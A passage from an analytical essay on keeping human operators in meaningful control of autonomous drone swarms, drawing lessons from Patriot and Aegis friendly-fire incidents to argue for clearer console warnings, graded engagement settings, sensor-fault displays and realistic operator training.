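The console should also show the current mode and what an order will do. In 2003 the tactical director ordered launchers to ready without realizing that this would fire them. A clear warning would probably have saved White, but not the Tornado, whose attackers meant to fire. Swarms create many chances for the same confusion, because an operator could approve new attacks just by redrawing a boundary. Before accepting the change, the console could show that the wider area contains four more vehicles and that the drones will attack them without further approval. It should also show what the drones will do if they lose contact. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) proposes a related test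 for legal reviewers, who should be able to say before a swarm flies where a human makes a judgment in each mode. The case for warning swarm operators what their orders will do rests only on analogy, mostly with one shootdown.

Operators need settings between off and fully automatic. Patriot crews had so few in 2003 that they improvised one by keeping launchers on standby, which failed when someone forgot what it did. The later Weapon Safe setting, which requires consent to each engagement, would probably have prevented the launch that followed. A swarm could let the operator allow attacks on vehicles but not people, hold back any target near a building, or make permission expire after ten minutes. But each added setting is one more that operators can forget. Aegis has long had many partial controls, and its crews still shot down an airliner and a friendly jet, because even a finely adjustable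 system can act on a wrong identification. The case for partial controls in swarms also rests only on analogy with air and missile defense.

The person who approves an attack should know which sensors are faulty. The *Gettysburg* crew treated missing IFF replies as evidence of a missile, without knowing that the equipment was losing friendly replies. A missing signal is weaker evidence when the sensor often loses such signals, and this applies to any sensor. In the experiment with ground targets, people did best against bad advice when they saw unranked data, which also gives some support to showing operators the evidence. A swarm's display could mark a drone whose position estimate has drifted under jamming, since that drone may search outside the approved area while reporting that it is inside.

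Agreement among drones can hide an error they share. Some swarms attack only when every member's own threshold is met, according to the Lieber Institute. Suppose each of three drones mistakes a certain kind of tractor for a rocket launcher 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in 8,000 cases. If they run the same software and view the tractor from the same side, they could all be wrong nearly once in 20 cases. In a swarm that follows a leader, the leader's error can spread to all the others.

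The same article recommends recording when sensors disagreed and whether the software's assessment switched back and forth. It also warns that the record can look orderly even if an enemy has slowly corrupted the data. No display can show a fault that the system hasn't detected, and the Tornado's IFF failure triggered no warning in the cockpit. One remedy is to test each drone on a known object before the mission, much as the RAF wanted to check every aircraft's IFF after takeoff.

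Crews should train on cases in which the machine is convincingly wrong. Hawley argues that trust should grow step by step from experience, and that operators who learn only fixed drills become as brittle as the software. The F/A-18 shootdown supports this, because soldiers had seen false tracks but their trainer could not reproduce them in the simulator. Training does not fully explain the shootdown, however, since Alpha's officers came from the same Army training and caught the error. Swarm crews could practice with decoys, wrecked tanks, ambulances parked beside military trucks, and friendly vehicles that have strayed into the area. Instructors should count good targets rejected as well as bad ones approved, or they may just train people to refuse. The evidence for this lesson, too, applies to swarms only by analogy, because the course that produced good results was for a Patriot unit.

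Hawley adds that the Pentagon usually leaves serious testing of how people use a system until its design is almost finished. If testers discover then that operators misunderstand an order, developers tend to add a paragraph to the manual instead of changing the console. Swarm developers can avoid this by having experienced operators try early versions with a few false targets mixed in, and by changing the approval screen before the Army or Navy buys thousands of drones that depend on it.
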